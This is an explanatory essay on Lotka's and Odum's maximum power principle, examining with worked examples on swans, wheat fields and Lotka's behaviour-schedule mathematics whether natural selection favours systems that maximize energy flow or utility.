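# The maximum power principle of Lotka and Odum as an argument that selection favors maximizers

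## Available energy, power and natural selection

According to the maximum power principle, the systems that prevail in competition are those that maximize useful power, meaning the rate at which they put energy into work that maintains them, makes them grow or lets them reproduce. The American ecologist Howard Odum named the principle in the second half of the twentieth century and applied it to organisms, ecosystems, economies and stars. He built on an argument that the mathematician and physical chemist Alfred Lotka made in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), that natural selection tends to increase the flow of energy through living things.

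The principle matters outside ecology because it seems to imply that if competition reliably leaves behind the systems that maximize some quantity, then anything that has survived long competition probably maximizes it. Judging that inference takes some physics and population biology.

### Energy that can do work

No process creates or destroys energy, but a living thing can run out of available energy, the part of an energy supply that can do work, such as lifting a wing. Engineers now call this exergy. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, define it as the work a system can perform on its way to equilibrium with its environment. Older authors often wrote "energy" when they meant available energy. Lotka was more careful. According to *What did Lotka really say?*, a later reassessment, his 1922 argument concerns available energy, not energy in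 general.

A swan on a lake shows the difference between energy and available energy. Cooling one cubic meter of water by one degree Celsius releases about 4,200 kilojoules of heat, more than a swan takes in as food in a day. The lake holds many times that amount, but the swan can't use it. Heat does work only while it flows from something hotter to something colder. Even a perfect engine can turn at most the fraction 1 − Tc/Th of that heat into work, where Th and Tc are the hotter and colder temperatures in kelvins. When the lake and the air are at the same temperature, the fraction is zero.

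OpenStax's textbook chapter *Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* gives a worked example of this loss. A perfect engine that receives 4,000 joules of heat at 600 kelvins and gives off its waste heat at 100 kelvins does 3,333 joules of work. If the same heat first leaks to a body at 250 kelvins without doing any work, a perfect engine that draws the heat from that body does only 2,400 joules of work. All 4,000 joules still exist after the leak, but 933 joules of possible work are permanently lost.

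The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained this through the behavior of molecules in an 1886 lecture, *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*. Visible motion requires all the molecules of a body to move in the same direction at the same speed, which is extremely improbable. Heat at one uniform temperature is the most probable arrangement. Boltzmann compared the two to white and black balls that start out in separate places. Shaking mixes them, and more shaking does not sort them again. Entropy measures how probable an arrangement is. It can fall in one place only if it rises by at least as much somewhere else, so a supply of available energy amounts to a supply of low entropy.

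The energy view of evolution descends from a remark in the same lecture. Boltzmann said that living things are in "a struggle for entropy", which they can draw on because energy passes from the hot sun to the cold earth. Hall and McWhirter insert "low" before "entropy", which is clearly what Boltzmann meant. Living things do not struggle for raw materials, he said, because air, water and soil are plentiful, or for energy, because every body holds it as heat. Plants spread their leaves to capture the sun's energy before it falls to the earth's temperature, and animals then fight over what the plants have made.

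Boltzmann gave this idea only a few lines in a physics lecture and offered no biological evidence for it. The part about raw materials is doubtful, because plants in a dense crop compete for water and nutrients as well as light, as Vain, Semchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use*. Boltzmann also made no claim about how much available energy the winners take. When animals compete for a resource, the winner need not be the one that gets the most of it.

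### Power, efficiency and energy flux in a swan's day

An organism runs on chemical differences, not on temperature differences as a steam engine does. Hall and McWhirter point out that once light has struck chlorophyll, the usable difference is the chemical one between carbohydrates and oxygen. Food holds available energy because it has not yet reacted with the oxygen around it.

*Spring diet and energy intake of whooper swans*, a field study at a wetland on the Yellow River in China, estimates that a swan feeding mostly on corn and reeds takes in 2,683 kJ of usable energy a day. It uses about 1,290 kJ, half of it on flying, which leaves a surplus of 1,393 kJ.

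Power is energy per unit of time, and one watt is one joule per second. Over the 86,400 seconds of a day, the swan's intake averages 31 watts and its expenditure 15. A bird that needed two days to eat the same food would take in the same energy at half the power. The rate matters in competition because faster birds eat the corn before slower rivals reach it.

Efficiency is useful output divided by input. If only the surplus counts as useful, the swan's efficiency is 1,393/2,683, or 52 percent. But the swan may have had to fly to reach its food, and if the energy it used for flying also counts as useful, its efficiency is 76 percent. Every statement about maximum useful power depends on what counts as useful, and ecologists have not agreed on a definition.

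Energy flux, or throughput, is a different quantity. Lotka defined it as the available energy "absorbed by and dissipated within the system per unit of time". The energy the swan uses in a day ends up as heat at roughly the temperature of the lake and can then do no more work. The surplus stays in the body as fat until the swan burns it or turns it into eggs. The definition also applies to the whole wetland, whose flux depends on how much sunlight the plants capture. A swan that eats corn a goose would otherwise have eaten raises its own flux without changing how much sunlight the plants capture.

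### Natural selection as a difference in rates of increase

Natural selection happens when types that pass on their traits multiply at different rates. The rate of increase, r, is the proportional growth rate of a type. If type A starts with A₀ members and grows at rate r_A, it has A₀·exp(r_A·t) members after time t. Do the same for type B and divide, and the logarithm of the ratio A/B turns out to change at a steady rate:

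ln(A/B) = ln(A₀/B₀) + (r_A − r_B)·t

Only the difference between the growth rates matters. If A grows by 5 percent a year and B by 3 percent, the ratio of A to B doubles about every 35 years. If A shrinks by 1 percent a year and B by 3 percent, the ratio doubles just as fast, even though the population is dying out.

Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, uses this difference as the measure of selection and explains when it fails. The formula with constant rates holds if neither crowding nor the mix of types affects the competition. In one of Chevin's simulations, two types multiply by 1.08 and 1.09 per generation while they are rare, but the environment supports the same maximum number of each. The faster type increases its share at first, but its advantage disappears as the population approaches its maximum size. So growth rates (r) in an empty environment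 can be poor predictors of which type wins in a crowded one.

Energy most obviously raises r through the surplus, which a swan, for example, can turn into eggs. Hall and McWhirter quote Hall's earlier argument that energy is a general resource, which an organism can divert to whatever problem it faces. This is the best reason to expect energy and reproduction to increase together. Bettencourt goes further in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, a commentary on Lotka, arguing that organisms that harvest more energy than others will sustain larger numbers, and that this must be true because it follows from the laws of physics.

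That claim is too strong. By the laws of physics, an animal with no available energy dies, but an animal with a larger intake need not leave more young, because getting food also uses energy. A hypothetical second type of swan that ranges more widely might take in 3,200 kJ a day and use 2,000 kJ to do it. Its intake would be 19 percent higher than the real bird's, but its surplus, 1,200 kJ, would be 14 percent lower. If the surplus determines how many young a swan raises, this type would raise fewer despite its greater energy flux.

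### Winning while the total falls

A type can also spread by making the whole population less productive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wheat field captures 100 units of light energy per plant each year. A short plant puts 20 units into its stem and the rest into seed. A tall plant puts 40 into its stem, but shades its neighbors and so captures twice as much light as a short plant in the same field.

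| Field | Seed energy, tall plant | Seed energy, short plant | Average per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short, one tall newcomer | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Half tall, half short | 93 | 47 | 70 |
| All tall, one short survivor | 60 | 30 | 60 |

In every row the tall plant makes twice as much seed as the short one. If each year's crop grows from a random sample of the previous year's seed, the ratio of tall to short plants doubles annually, a difference in r of ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. Tall plants that start as 1 percent of the field make up 91 percent after ten years, and average seed output falls from 80 units toward 60. The field captures 100 units of light per plant throughout, but an increasing share goes into stems.

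Knapp, Döring and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Selection Towards Wild-Type in Composite Cross Populations of Winter Wheat*, observed something close to this on farms. They crossed 20 wheat varieties, mixed the seed, sowed it at four sites in southern England, and each year resowed a sample of each site's own harvest without choosing among the plants. After ten generations, gene variants that make wheat taller had become more common at all four sites. When the team grew 19 of the parent varieties, each in its own plots, the variants that added height tended to reduce grain yield (a correlation of −0.70).

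They did not measure a fall in yield in the mixed fields, so the decline is inferred from those two results. It is also a decline in grain only. The variants that added height were associated with a smaller share of the plant's mass in grain, and a stand of tall wheat may well capture at least as much light as a stand of short wheat.

Vain and colleagues selected among whole plots of oat and barley in Estonia, rather than among individual plants. They grew eight to ten plots of each crop, kept seed only from the plot with the highest protein yield, and repeated this for eight generations. Grain and protein yields ended above those of the first field generation, although the gains slowed, and the plants grew fewer roots. Barley, but not oat, also improved relative to ordinary commercial varieties. Because each crop had only one line of descent, the team could not rule out chance genetic change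 or hybrid vigor as causes. Still, the results fit the view that plants under individual selection put more into competing than is good for the crop.

### Maximizers, and three claims about them

A maximizer is a system whose behavior makes some stated quantity as large as constraints such as scarce matter or energy allow. The definition can be applied only after someone names the quantity. In the invented wheat field, plants have only two heights to choose from, and growing tall gives each plant the most seed it can get whatever its neighbors do, so the tall plant maximizes its own seed. The field as a whole does not maximize seed, because it ends up with the smallest output of any mixture of the two heights.

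A utility function assigns numbers to options so that an agent's choices can be described as picking the option with the highest number. If a swan always takes corn over reeds, reeds over rice and corn over rice, then the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for corn, reeds and rice describe its choices. The swan need not calculate anything, and the numbers need not measure energy. A swan that always picked the safest feeding site would also have a utility function. If the swan took corn over reeds, reeds over rice and rice over corn, no set of numbers would fit. Coherence arguments in decision theory hold that an agent with such circular preferences will accept losses it could have avoided.

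The question is whether competition favors maximizers and, if so, what they maximize. The candidates include intake, surplus, efficiency and number of descendants. As the example of the two swans showed, the animal with the higher intake may not have the larger surplus. When Lotka, Odum and their followers write about maxima, they conflate three claims that need separate evidence.

The principle may mean that the winner of a competition takes up more energy than the losers. The tall wheat plant fits this reading, but the wide-ranging swan takes up more energy than its competitors and still loses.

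The principle may mean that the energy flow through the whole system rises as the winners spread. In a hypothetical field where tall plants only take light from short ones, the total flow stays the same. It would rise if a newcomer tapped a source that no other plant was using, for instance by putting out leaves earlier in the spring. Hall and McWhirter remark that both Lotka and Odum were ambiguous about whether the mechanism works on single species or on whole systems, but they treat the question as unimportant for their discussion. It is important for an argument about maximizers, because the answer determines whether the plant or the field is the maximizer.

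The claim that selection favors maximizers may also mean that survivors behave as if they were maximizing something. That is, their behavior matches what a calculation would have picked, whether or not any calculation takes place. Measurements of energy flow are only indirect evidence on this point. Selection acts among the types present, so when the taller of two wheats takes over a field, it has beaten one rival, and a third type that nobody sowed might have beaten both. To show that the survivor is a maximizer, an ecologist would have to compare it with every type the constraints allowed.

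## 1922: Lotka's argument that natural selection increases energy flow

Lotka's *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, a five-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, argues that selection favors organisms that are good at getting and using available energy, and that the total flow of energy through life therefore tends to grow. The argument moves from individual competitors to the whole living world, and some of its steps are much stronger than others.

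### From the winner's gain to a larger total

Lotka takes from Boltzmann the premise that organisms compete for available energy. He infers that the advantage goes to those whose "energy-capturing devices" best direct it "into channels favorable to the preservation of the species". This is hard to dispute, because it covers both how much energy an organism captures and how it uses that energy. A hypothetical swan that ranges widely captures more energy than its rivals but wastes the gain on flying, so Lotka's premise does not imply that selection favors it.

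The better-equipped types increase in number or mass. At first, Lotka says, this mainly changes the path of the energy, as when swans eat corn that geese would have eaten. But if living things leave some available energy unused, an organism may arise that can use it. Selection will preserve and increase that organism too, which raises the total energy flow through the living world.

Much depends on the surplus. Suppose 100 units of light energy reach a field each day and the resident plants capture 60. A new plant arrives and captures 10.

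| How the newcomer gets its 10 units | Residents capture | Whole field captures |
|---|---|---|
| It uses light that no plant was using | 60 | 70 |
| It shades the residents | 50 | 60 |
| It poisons the residents' soil and takes some of their light | 40 | 50 |

If 10 units are enough for the newcomer to outgrow the residents, it spreads in all three cases. The field's total rises in only one of them, although 40 units were going unused in each. Unused light is necessary for the total to rise, but not sufficient.

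Lotka writes that selection increases the total energy flux "in every instance considered", so long as unused matter and energy remain. He generalizes only from organisms that enlarge the flux. He mentions the diversion of energy from competitors as a first effect but doesn't pursue it, and he never considers an organism that gains by reducing what its rivals can capture.

### More mass, or faster turnover

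One way the total energy flux can grow is through an increase in the total mass of organisms. Lotka says that where suitable matter is unused, selection favors organisms that build it into living bodies, provided there is also unused energy to sustain them. The flux then grows with the mass because the two are proportional, "other things equal."

Lotka's argument needs selection for living mass and selection for energy flux to favor the same outcome, but they can conflict because the energy used per unit of mass is often not constant. If the living mass of a region grows from 10 units to 15 while the energy each unit uses per year falls from 6 to 3, the total flux drops from 60 to 45. Something like this could happen when trees replace grass, since much of a tree is wood that uses little energy.

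Where matter is scarce, energy flow can still increase if the same matter circulates faster. Lotka illustrates this with American farming. The United States then produced about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories of food a year, which fed 105 million people, whom he counted as 88 million adults eating 4,270 kilocalories a day. If farmers could make crops grow twice as fast and harvested two crops a year instead of one, each crop would stand for half as long, so the average mass of plants in the fields would not change. The land would feed twice as many people, and if the population doubled, so would the energy flux through people and the organisms they eat.

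The arithmetic is right, but the example does not involve natural selection. Farmers who double their harvest get to eat it. In the wild, an organism that speeds up the circulation of matter may benefit its competitors just as much as itself. Suppose type A returns nutrients to the soil faster and thereby raises the growth rates of both A and its rival B by the same amount, b. The difference that drives selection is then

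(r_A + b) − (r_B + b) = r_A − r_B

The benefit cancels out, so if returning the nutrients also reduces type A's own survival or reproduction, A loses ground, even though the region's energy flux would have been higher with more of A in it. Lotka says that selection will preserve a "group of organisms" that speeds up circulation. This holds if the group keeps most of the benefit, a condition he does not state.

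Lotka concludes that selection pushes the total energy flux toward a maximum, so far as this is "compatible with the constraints" on the system. Even if every step of his argument held, he would have shown only that the flux increases while there is room for it to do so. This is a weaker result, because a quantity can keep rising and still level off well below the highest value that the constraints allow.

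### A law of selection and a law of evolution

Lotka warns against reading his result as a law of evolution, because selection can only choose among existing types and something else has to generate them. A simple chemical reaction has few possible products, so selection has little to choose from, but no such limit is known for types of organism. Lotka therefore thinks that types able to increase the energy flux will probably turn up "sooner or later", and that in this case the law of selection also becomes a law of evolution.

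That is a guess about variation, and Lotka presents it as one. Even a very large variety of types may not include a particular type. A new type also has to descend from existing ones through intermediate forms that can survive, so an organism that would capture far more energy may never appear if those forms do badly.

Evolution may also have no best type to arrive at. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, points to populations in which the best trait depends on which other types are common, as in rock-paper-scissors. Type A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. Selection operates throughout, but it need not drive any quantity to a maximum. If the three types capture different amounts of energy, the population's energy flux can rise and fall with the cycle. The report concludes that recasting natural selection as a maximum principle of the kind physicists use may be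 inappropriate.

### Johnstone's objection and the case of limited energy

After writing the paper, Lotka received James Johnstone's book *The Mechanism of Life*, which came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that life slows the increase of entropy. Johnstone held that plants store sunlight that would otherwise have become heat at once, and that selection among animals eliminates wasteful activity. Lotka answered in an addendum that the first animals, in a world of plants, must have sped up the dissipation of energy. Even if animals later became less wasteful, he argued, Johnstone would have to show that plants and animals together had evolved toward less dissipation.

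Lotka's reply is sound but incomplete, because over a long period living things cannot dissipate more energy than plants capture. Animals that use up a store of plant matter raise the energy flux for a while, but they raise it permanently only if what they return to the air and soil lets plants capture more light. Hall and McWhirter supply this missing step when they explain the reply, noting that animals fertilize plants.

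Lotka concedes that where the supply of available energy is limited, "the advantage will go to that organism ..." in using what it captures. Where the supply can expand, economy still helps, but eventually two equally economical groups will compete, and the one better at tapping unused sources will have the advantage. Hall and McWhirter say that economy wins when energy is scarce and high flux wins when it is abundant, whereas Lotka gives economy some value in both cases.

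Later summaries sometimes omit the distinction. According to *A null model for testing thermodynamic optimization in ecological systems* (2011), Lotka reasoned that if energy is limited, individuals that acquire it faster have an advantage, so the rate of acquisition tends to a maximum. An individual may well gain by taking a larger share of a limited supply, but the total cannot rise, and in this case Lotka expected the advantage to go to individuals that use energy most economically.

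His rule for limited energy is also too simple. It holds if competitors capture equal amounts of energy and differ only in how efficiently they use it. When they can take energy from each other, the less efficient type may win. Suppose the invented field of tall and short wheat again has a fixed supply of 100 units of light per plant, but a tall stem now uses 50 units instead of 40. In an evenly mixed field, each tall plant captures 133 units and makes 83 units of seed, an efficiency of 62.5 percent. Each short plant captures 67 units and makes 47 units of seed, an efficiency of 70 percent. The tall plants still take over because they make more seed.

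### "Compatible with the constraints"

Lotka ends the addendum by admitting that the meaning of the phrase "compatible with the constraints" still had to be established. *A null model for testing thermodynamic optimization in ecological systems* observes that all principles of this kind state that some property of a real system is a maximum or minimum among all the states available to it. Lotka's phrase matters because such a statement has content only if someone can say which states are available before looking at the outcome.

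Some constraints, such as the amount of sunlight or phosphorus, are easy to specify independently, but others are harder. In the field with the soil-poisoning plant, total capture fell from 60 units to 50. Given only the limits of sunlight and soil, 50 is not a maximum, because the same field captured 60 before the plant arrived. A defender of the principle might reply that the poison is itself a constraint and that 50 is the most the field can capture in its presence. But if the effects of competition count as constraints, whatever state competition produces is the only one available, so it is a maximum by definition.

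Hall and McWhirter consider the clause an improvement because it allows for high efficiency when energy is scarce and lower efficiency when energy is plentiful. This works for a single organism with a fixed intake. Useful output is intake times efficiency, so the most efficient organism also has the greatest useful power. But this does not rescue the claim about total energy flux, which equals the fixed supply whichever organism wins. Hall and McWhirter also report Enrico Sciubba's suggestion that the clause agrees with the modern picture of evolution as opportunism that depends on the environment. It may, but Lotka's principle was supposed to give evolution a fixed direction, which opportunism lacks.

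### Natural selection as a law of physics

Lotka went further in a companion paper in the same issue, *Natural Selection as a Physical Principle*, where he proposed that natural selection functions as a fundamental law alongside the first two laws of thermodynamics. Those two laws rule out some events, he wrote in a passage that Hall and McWhirter quote, but "do not tell us what does happen". Energy is never created and total entropy never falls, but countless different histories of life would obey both rules. He argued that natural selection supplies some of the missing information.

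Chemicals sealed in a flask at a fixed temperature and volume settle into the same final state whichever catalysts are present, so thermodynamics can predict that state. A pond under steady sunlight never settles in this way, because energy keeps passing through it. Thermodynamics alone can't predict how the pond will develop, because that also depends on which organisms live there and how they multiply.

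Selection helps to explain which organisms those are, but it acts through their rates of increase. The laws of thermodynamics do not determine how an organism's rate of increase depends on its energy flux. That relationship is set by the organism's biology and differs from one species to another.

In *What did Lotka really say?* (2011), Sciubba defends Lotka's reasoning against some of his followers. Because Lotka meant available energy, or exergy, Sciubba renames the postulate the "maximum exergy rate principle". He regrets that its best-known followers were ecologists who measured something other than exergy. He also rejects simply equating Lotka's principle with the claim that systems evolve to produce entropy as fast as possible, or with the claim that they evolve to produce as little as possible. He finds that it can take either form only under strict extra conditions, which differ between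 the two.

Sciubba's reading clarifies the principle but does not make it more likely to be true. *Thermodynamics of metabolic energy conversion under muscle load* (2017) agrees with him that Lotka was concerned with the capture of free energy, which is closely related to exergy. It attributes the later maximum power principle to a misunderstanding of Lotka and does not accept the principle as fundamental. It says that a working muscle loses free energy in the intake, in the body's resting metabolism, and inside the muscle as it works. The greater these losses, the less we can infer from an organism's intake about what it can do. However, the paper's account of Lotka is a little narrow, since his premise was about directing energy as well as capturing it.

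Bettencourt reads Lotka as equating fitness with the ability to obtain energy, and holds that by the laws of physics a type that harvests more must sustain larger numbers. But those laws set only an upper limit on numbers. If a type takes up F units of energy a day and each member needs at least m units to stay alive, its numbers cannot exceed F/m. A type that takes up 60 units and needs 3 per member can have at most 20 members, while a type that takes up 50 and needs 2 can have up to 25. So the type with the smaller harvest can be more numerous, and disease or predators may keep either type below its limit. Bettencourt's argument also compares an organism with its rivals, so it does not support a conclusion about the total energy flow through an ecosystem.

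### The world engine of 1925

Lotka, in *Elements of Physical Biology*, his book of 1925, set the argument inside a picture of all life as one machine. He begins with a steam engine. Water takes in heat, does work, gives off waste heat and returns to its starting state, over and over. The engine's output per unit of time is

W = k·M·n

where M is the mass of the working substance, n the number of cycles it completes per unit of time, and k a constant for the given engine and conditions. The two routes to higher flux in the 1922 paper correspond to a larger M and a larger n.

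Organisms are engines of this kind, except that many of them store energy in the substance they are made of and so grow as they run. A plant and the animal that eats it form a coupled pair, in which the waste end of one engine feeds the other. Plants alone would cycle matter slowly, Lotka says, because dead plants decay slowly into the carbon dioxide that new plants need. Animals burn plant matter faster. All species, together with parts of the air, water and soil, form one "world engine". He compares it to a mill wheel turning under a stream of sunlight, much of which misses the wheel. It seems to him a "singularly futile engine", since it spends all its work on feeding and repairing itself.

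Lotka's 1922 argument requires that some available energy go unused, and the figures he collected suggest that nearly all of it did. Green plants absorbed about 0.12 percent of the solar energy that reached the ground, and forests accounted for two thirds of that. A good wheat crop stored about 0.04 percent of the sunlight that fell on it over ninety days.

The 1922 paper's condition requires unused matter as well as unused light. Lotka points out that the world engine contains many smaller wheels, and that a shortage of a single ingredient in one of them may limit the output of the whole. A field can receive far more light than its plants can use and still have no room for growth because it lacks phosphorus.

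The wheat figure also depends on whether evaporation counts. Lotka cites an estimate that a plant stores only 1 to 5 percent as much energy as it dissipates while growing, mostly by evaporating water from its leaves. If evaporation counts, the wheat's energy flux is 20 to 100 times the energy stored in the crop, and a plant could raise its flux by losing more water, without growing more or producing more seed.

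In the next chapter, the book returns to the collective effect of organisms' struggle for energy, and Lotka is more hesitant than in 1922. He says that animals speed up the dissipation of the sun's energy while plants work in the opposite direction, and that even among animals, a species that uses its resources economically has an advantage. He finds it hard to see how any general principle could determine the balance between these tendencies. He still thinks it probable that while a large surplus of energy goes to waste, a species that learns to use some of it will prosper and the total energy flux will rise. Economy would matter fully only once life used the available supply more completely. He expects humans to lead the way by learning to use more of the sunlight.

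Life's total energy flux has probably grown over its history, but this does not confirm Lotka's explanation, because another explanation predicts the same trend. *Natural reward as the fundamental macroevolutionary force* (2019) questions whether direct contests between high-flux and low-flux species were common enough to explain the growth. It proposes instead that as life became larger and more complex, organisms higher in the food chain drew on the energy stored in the bodies below them. The total would then have risen as a by-product of life's expansion, with occasional reinforcement from direct competition, for instance when continents merged and their species met. Competition experiments can test whether the species with the higher flux wins, but not whether such wins shaped the history of life.

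Lotka wrote in 1925 that it was tempting to see a maximum law in this, but he warned against announcing one too early. He had in mind the "principle of maximum work" of the chemists Julius Thomsen and Marcellin Berthelot, who held that spontaneous chemical changes go in the direction that releases the most heat. Many do, but ammonium nitrate dissolves in water spontaneously and cools it.

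## 1921 to 1948: Lotka on when an organism's preferences serve its growth

In the chapter of *Elements of Physical Biology* where he warned about maximum laws, Lotka also considered a different kind of maximum, the fastest rate at which a species can multiply. He asked how an animal should divide its energy among its activities to reach that rate, and when an animal that simply does what it likes will divide its energy the same way. He concluded that this happens if and only if the pleasure the animal takes in things is proportional to their effect on the rate of increase, r.

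### The behavior schedule

An animal has to spend energy to get energy, and it also spends it on shelter, warmth and young. Lotka's term for how the animal divides its energy is its behavior schedule, which gives the fraction of its total daily expenditure E that goes to each activity j. Each activity keeps some quantity u_j, such as the food caught per day, at a certain level.

Lotka gives the example of a person who takes in and uses 3,000 kilocalories a day. He chose the figures arbitrarily but tried to keep them realistic.

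| What the energy maintains | Kilocalories a day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Body temperature of 98 °F | 2,500 | 83.3% |
| Food supply of 3,000 kilocalories | 180 | 6.0% |
| House rent of $2.00 | 130 | 4.3% |
| Population growth of 1 percent a year | 100 | 3.3% |
| Clothing worth $0.75 | 60 | 2.0% |
| Sundries worth $0.25 | 30 | 1.0% |

The average productivity of an activity is its yield per unit of energy used. This person gets 3,000 kilocalories of food from 180 kilocalories of work, or about 17 per kilocalorie. Whether working a little longer is worthwhile depends on the marginal productivity, p_j = ∂u_j/∂E_j, which is the yield of the next unit of energy. If another 10 kilocalories of work would yield only 100 kilocalories of food, the marginal productivity is 10, even though the average so far is about 17.

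Productivity depends on an animal's body and senses. To estimate a predator's catch, Lotka borrowed from the theory of gases, which calculates how often moving molecules collide. A predator that travels at speed v and notices prey within a strip of width s searches an area v·s per unit of time. With N prey per unit of area, and a fraction c of encounters ending in a capture, it catches

c·v·s·N

prey per unit of time. Suppose it covers 10 miles a day, notices prey within a strip 0.02 miles wide, and hunts where 50 prey live on each square mile. It then meets 10 prey a day, and if it wins three encounters in ten, it catches three. Doubling the width of the strip or the speed would double the catch, but the extra speed would also use more energy.

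Lotka compares such traits on a common scale, measuring each trait's value to the species by how much a small improvement in it changes r. If one unit of sharper sight raises r by 0.02 and one unit of sharper hearing raises it by 0.01, the species could gain one unit of sight and lose two of hearing with no change in its growth rate.

### The division of energy that maximizes r

Lotka wrote that physical build more or less fixes the behavior schedule in plants and the simplest animals, while higher animals, and humans above all, can choose among schedules. He reasoned that if flexible behavior is superior, the choices it produces must tend toward schedules that help the species grow. In the ideal case of perfect adaptation, those choices would maximize r.

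Spending one more unit of energy on activity j has two effects. It raises u_j by p_j, and it tires the animal. Let f be the animal's fatigue and k_j the fatigue that one more unit of energy spent on activity j adds. If the effect on r is positive, the animal should do more of the activity, and if it is negative, less. At the maximum of r, the two effects therefore cancel for every activity:

(∂r/∂u_j)·p_j + (∂r/∂f)·k_j = 0

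The rule becomes simpler if the animal has a fixed amount of energy to spend and every activity is equally tiring. Fatigue is then the same however the animal divides its energy, and r is highest when the last unit of energy spent on each activity adds the same amount to r.

Suppose a swan has 100 units of energy a day to divide between warming its eggs and guarding them. It spends x on warming and y on guarding, and the rate of increase of its type, in percent a year, is

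r = 2√x + √y

Because of the square roots, each further unit of energy adds less to r than the one before. If the swan splits its energy evenly, one more unit of warming adds 0.14 to r and one more unit of guarding adds 0.07, so it should warm more and guard less. With 80 units spent on warming and 20 on guarding, both figures are 0.11, and r is at its maximum of 22.4.

### When an animal that follows its tastes maximizes r

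Real animals do not aim at a high r. People, Lotka says, act on their tastes, desires, pleasures and pains, at least in the part of their behavior that they choose. He let Ω stand for an individual's total pleasure, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto called ophelimity and which corresponds roughly to what economists call utility. An animal that makes Ω as large as it can will divide its energy so that

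(∂Ω/∂u_j)·p_j + (∂Ω/∂f)·k_j = 0

for every activity. This differs from the condition for maximum r only in that marginal utilities have replaced the marginal effects on r. The two conditions therefore lead to the same division if and only if

∂Ω/∂u_j = c·∂r/∂u_j

for every activity, where c is the same positive number throughout. The same c has to apply to fatigue as well, or the animal will work too much or too little.

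A swan whose pleasure is √x + √y does not meet this condition. It values warming and guarding equally, but warming does twice as much for r. It settles on an even split, where both activities offer it equal pleasure, and r is 21.2 instead of 22.4.

The size of c does not affect an organism's choices. A swan that felt every pleasure and pain ten times as strongly would choose the same things, so an observer can learn from its choices how it values one thing relative to another, but not how much either is worth in units of r.

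Lotka knew this, but in an earlier version of the argument, from 1914, he tried to get around it with data on wages. He took one day's work per day as his unit of labor, priced it at the average wage of two dollars, and set its effect on r at −1. It followed that working long enough to earn one more cent a day would lower r by 0.005, which would halve a growth rate of 1 percent a year. Lotka saw that this looked wrong. He blamed the way monopolies and capital affect wages, and suggested that fatigue makes people stop well before work harms them. But the method itself was at fault, because once a day's work is the unit, its effect on r depends on births and deaths and can't be worked out from wages.

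### The cost of an error of valuation

Lotka called a departure from the right proportions an "error of valuation" and derived a formula for the effect of a small error on r. We can calculate this effect directly for the swan. Let its pleasure be w√x + √y, where the weight w should be 2.

| Weight the swan puts on warming | Energy split, warming/guarding | r, percent a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
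| 2.00 | 80/20 | 22.36 | none |
| 1.73 | 75/25 | 22.32 | 0.2% |
| 1.53 | 70/30 | 22.21 | 0.7% |
| 1.22 | 60/40 | 21.82 | 2.4% |
| 1.00 | 50/50 | 21.21 | 5.1% |

Small errors reduce r very little because r is nearly flat around its maximum. Misplacing 10 units of energy reduces r almost four times as much as misplacing 5.

This affects how closely we can expect selection to match an animal's tastes to r. If the types grow at constant rates, swans with the right tastes take about 60 years to double their numbers relative to swans that split evenly, and about 1,700 years relative to swans that split 75/25. In a small population, chance can easily outweigh the second advantage. Selection should therefore remove large errors of valuation but leave many small ones, so the survivors come near the maximum of r without reaching it.

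In 1914 Lotka gave some human examples of such errors. A drunkard overvalues alcohol and spends too much of his earnings on it. A lazy person exaggerates how unpleasant fatigue is, while an overenergetic one ignores fatigue and keeps working after the injury outweighs the gain.

Lotka defined the true value of a thing by its effect on r, though, so an "error" of valuation in his sense need not be an error of reasoning. A couple who would rather have a larger house than a third child make such an error, but their preferences can be perfectly consistent and fit a utility function as well as anyone's. A badly adapted animal can be a maximizer too. The swan that splits its energy evenly, for example, maximizes √x + √y.

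### Is flexible behavior adaptive?

Lotka took his reason for expecting tastes to agree with r from the English philosopher Herbert Spencer. Spencer argued that animals that enjoyed harmful actions and disliked beneficial ones would have died out, so the surviving species must on average enjoy what is good for them. This is a good argument that pleasures roughly match what is beneficial, but it does not show that they are in the right proportions, as Lotka's condition requires.

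In 1925 Lotka admitted that people take the superiority of flexible behavior for granted, "perhaps in a measure unjustly". Selection can also improve a fixed schedule. If a swan's genes fixed the split between warming and guarding, types closer to 80/20 would spread until nearly every swan behaved as if it were maximizing r, although none chose to. Lotka described a clockwork toy beetle with a feeler that touches the table. When the feeler slips over the edge, a second wheel drops and turns the beetle, which then runs along the edge without falling. The beetle behaves as if it wanted to stay on the table, but its spring and wheels fully explain its behavior.

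Flexibility has an advantage when conditions change, but only if the animal's tastes are right in the new conditions as well. Two swans can behave identically in one habitat and differently in another:

- The first swan's pleasure is 2√(warmth) + √(safety), which is the same as r.
- The second swan's pleasure is 4·ln(warmth) + ln(safety), where ln is the natural logarithm.

As long as each unit of energy provides one unit of warmth or of safety, both swans choose 80/20. The second swan's marginal utilities are proportional to the marginal effects on r at that point, though not at most others. If the swans move to an island where each unit of energy spent on guarding provides four units of safety, the formula for r becomes 2√x + 2√y, and the best split is 50/50, with r = 28.3. The first swan switches to that split. The second swan stays at 80/20, as a swan with a fixed schedule would, and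 its r is 26.8.

So Lotka's condition has to hold only at the division the animal chooses. In a constant habitat, selection doesn't favor an animal whose utility is r over one whose utility agrees with r only at that point. Even a perfectly adapted animal may therefore fail to maximize r in conditions its ancestors never met.

### Prices and energy

If the value of a thing to an animal depended on its energy content, an animal that maximized utility would also maximize its energy intake. Several writers around 1900 applied similar theories to human economies, and the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald thought that the availability of an energy supply determined its price. Lotka rejected the idea in 1921 and again in 1925. His 1921 note was about the economic conversion factors of energy, the rates at which different forms of energy exchange for one another on the market.

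Lotka compared buying energy to using a chocolate machine. One penny always releases one bar, which holds a definite amount of energy, but no law of physics connects the penny with the bar. The penny releases energy that is already stored, and the builder could have made the machine give two bars instead. By contrast, a given amount of mechanical work always turns into the same amount of heat, whatever the machine. According to Lotka, prices are fairly stable because the mechanism behind them, human beings and their societies, changes slowly.

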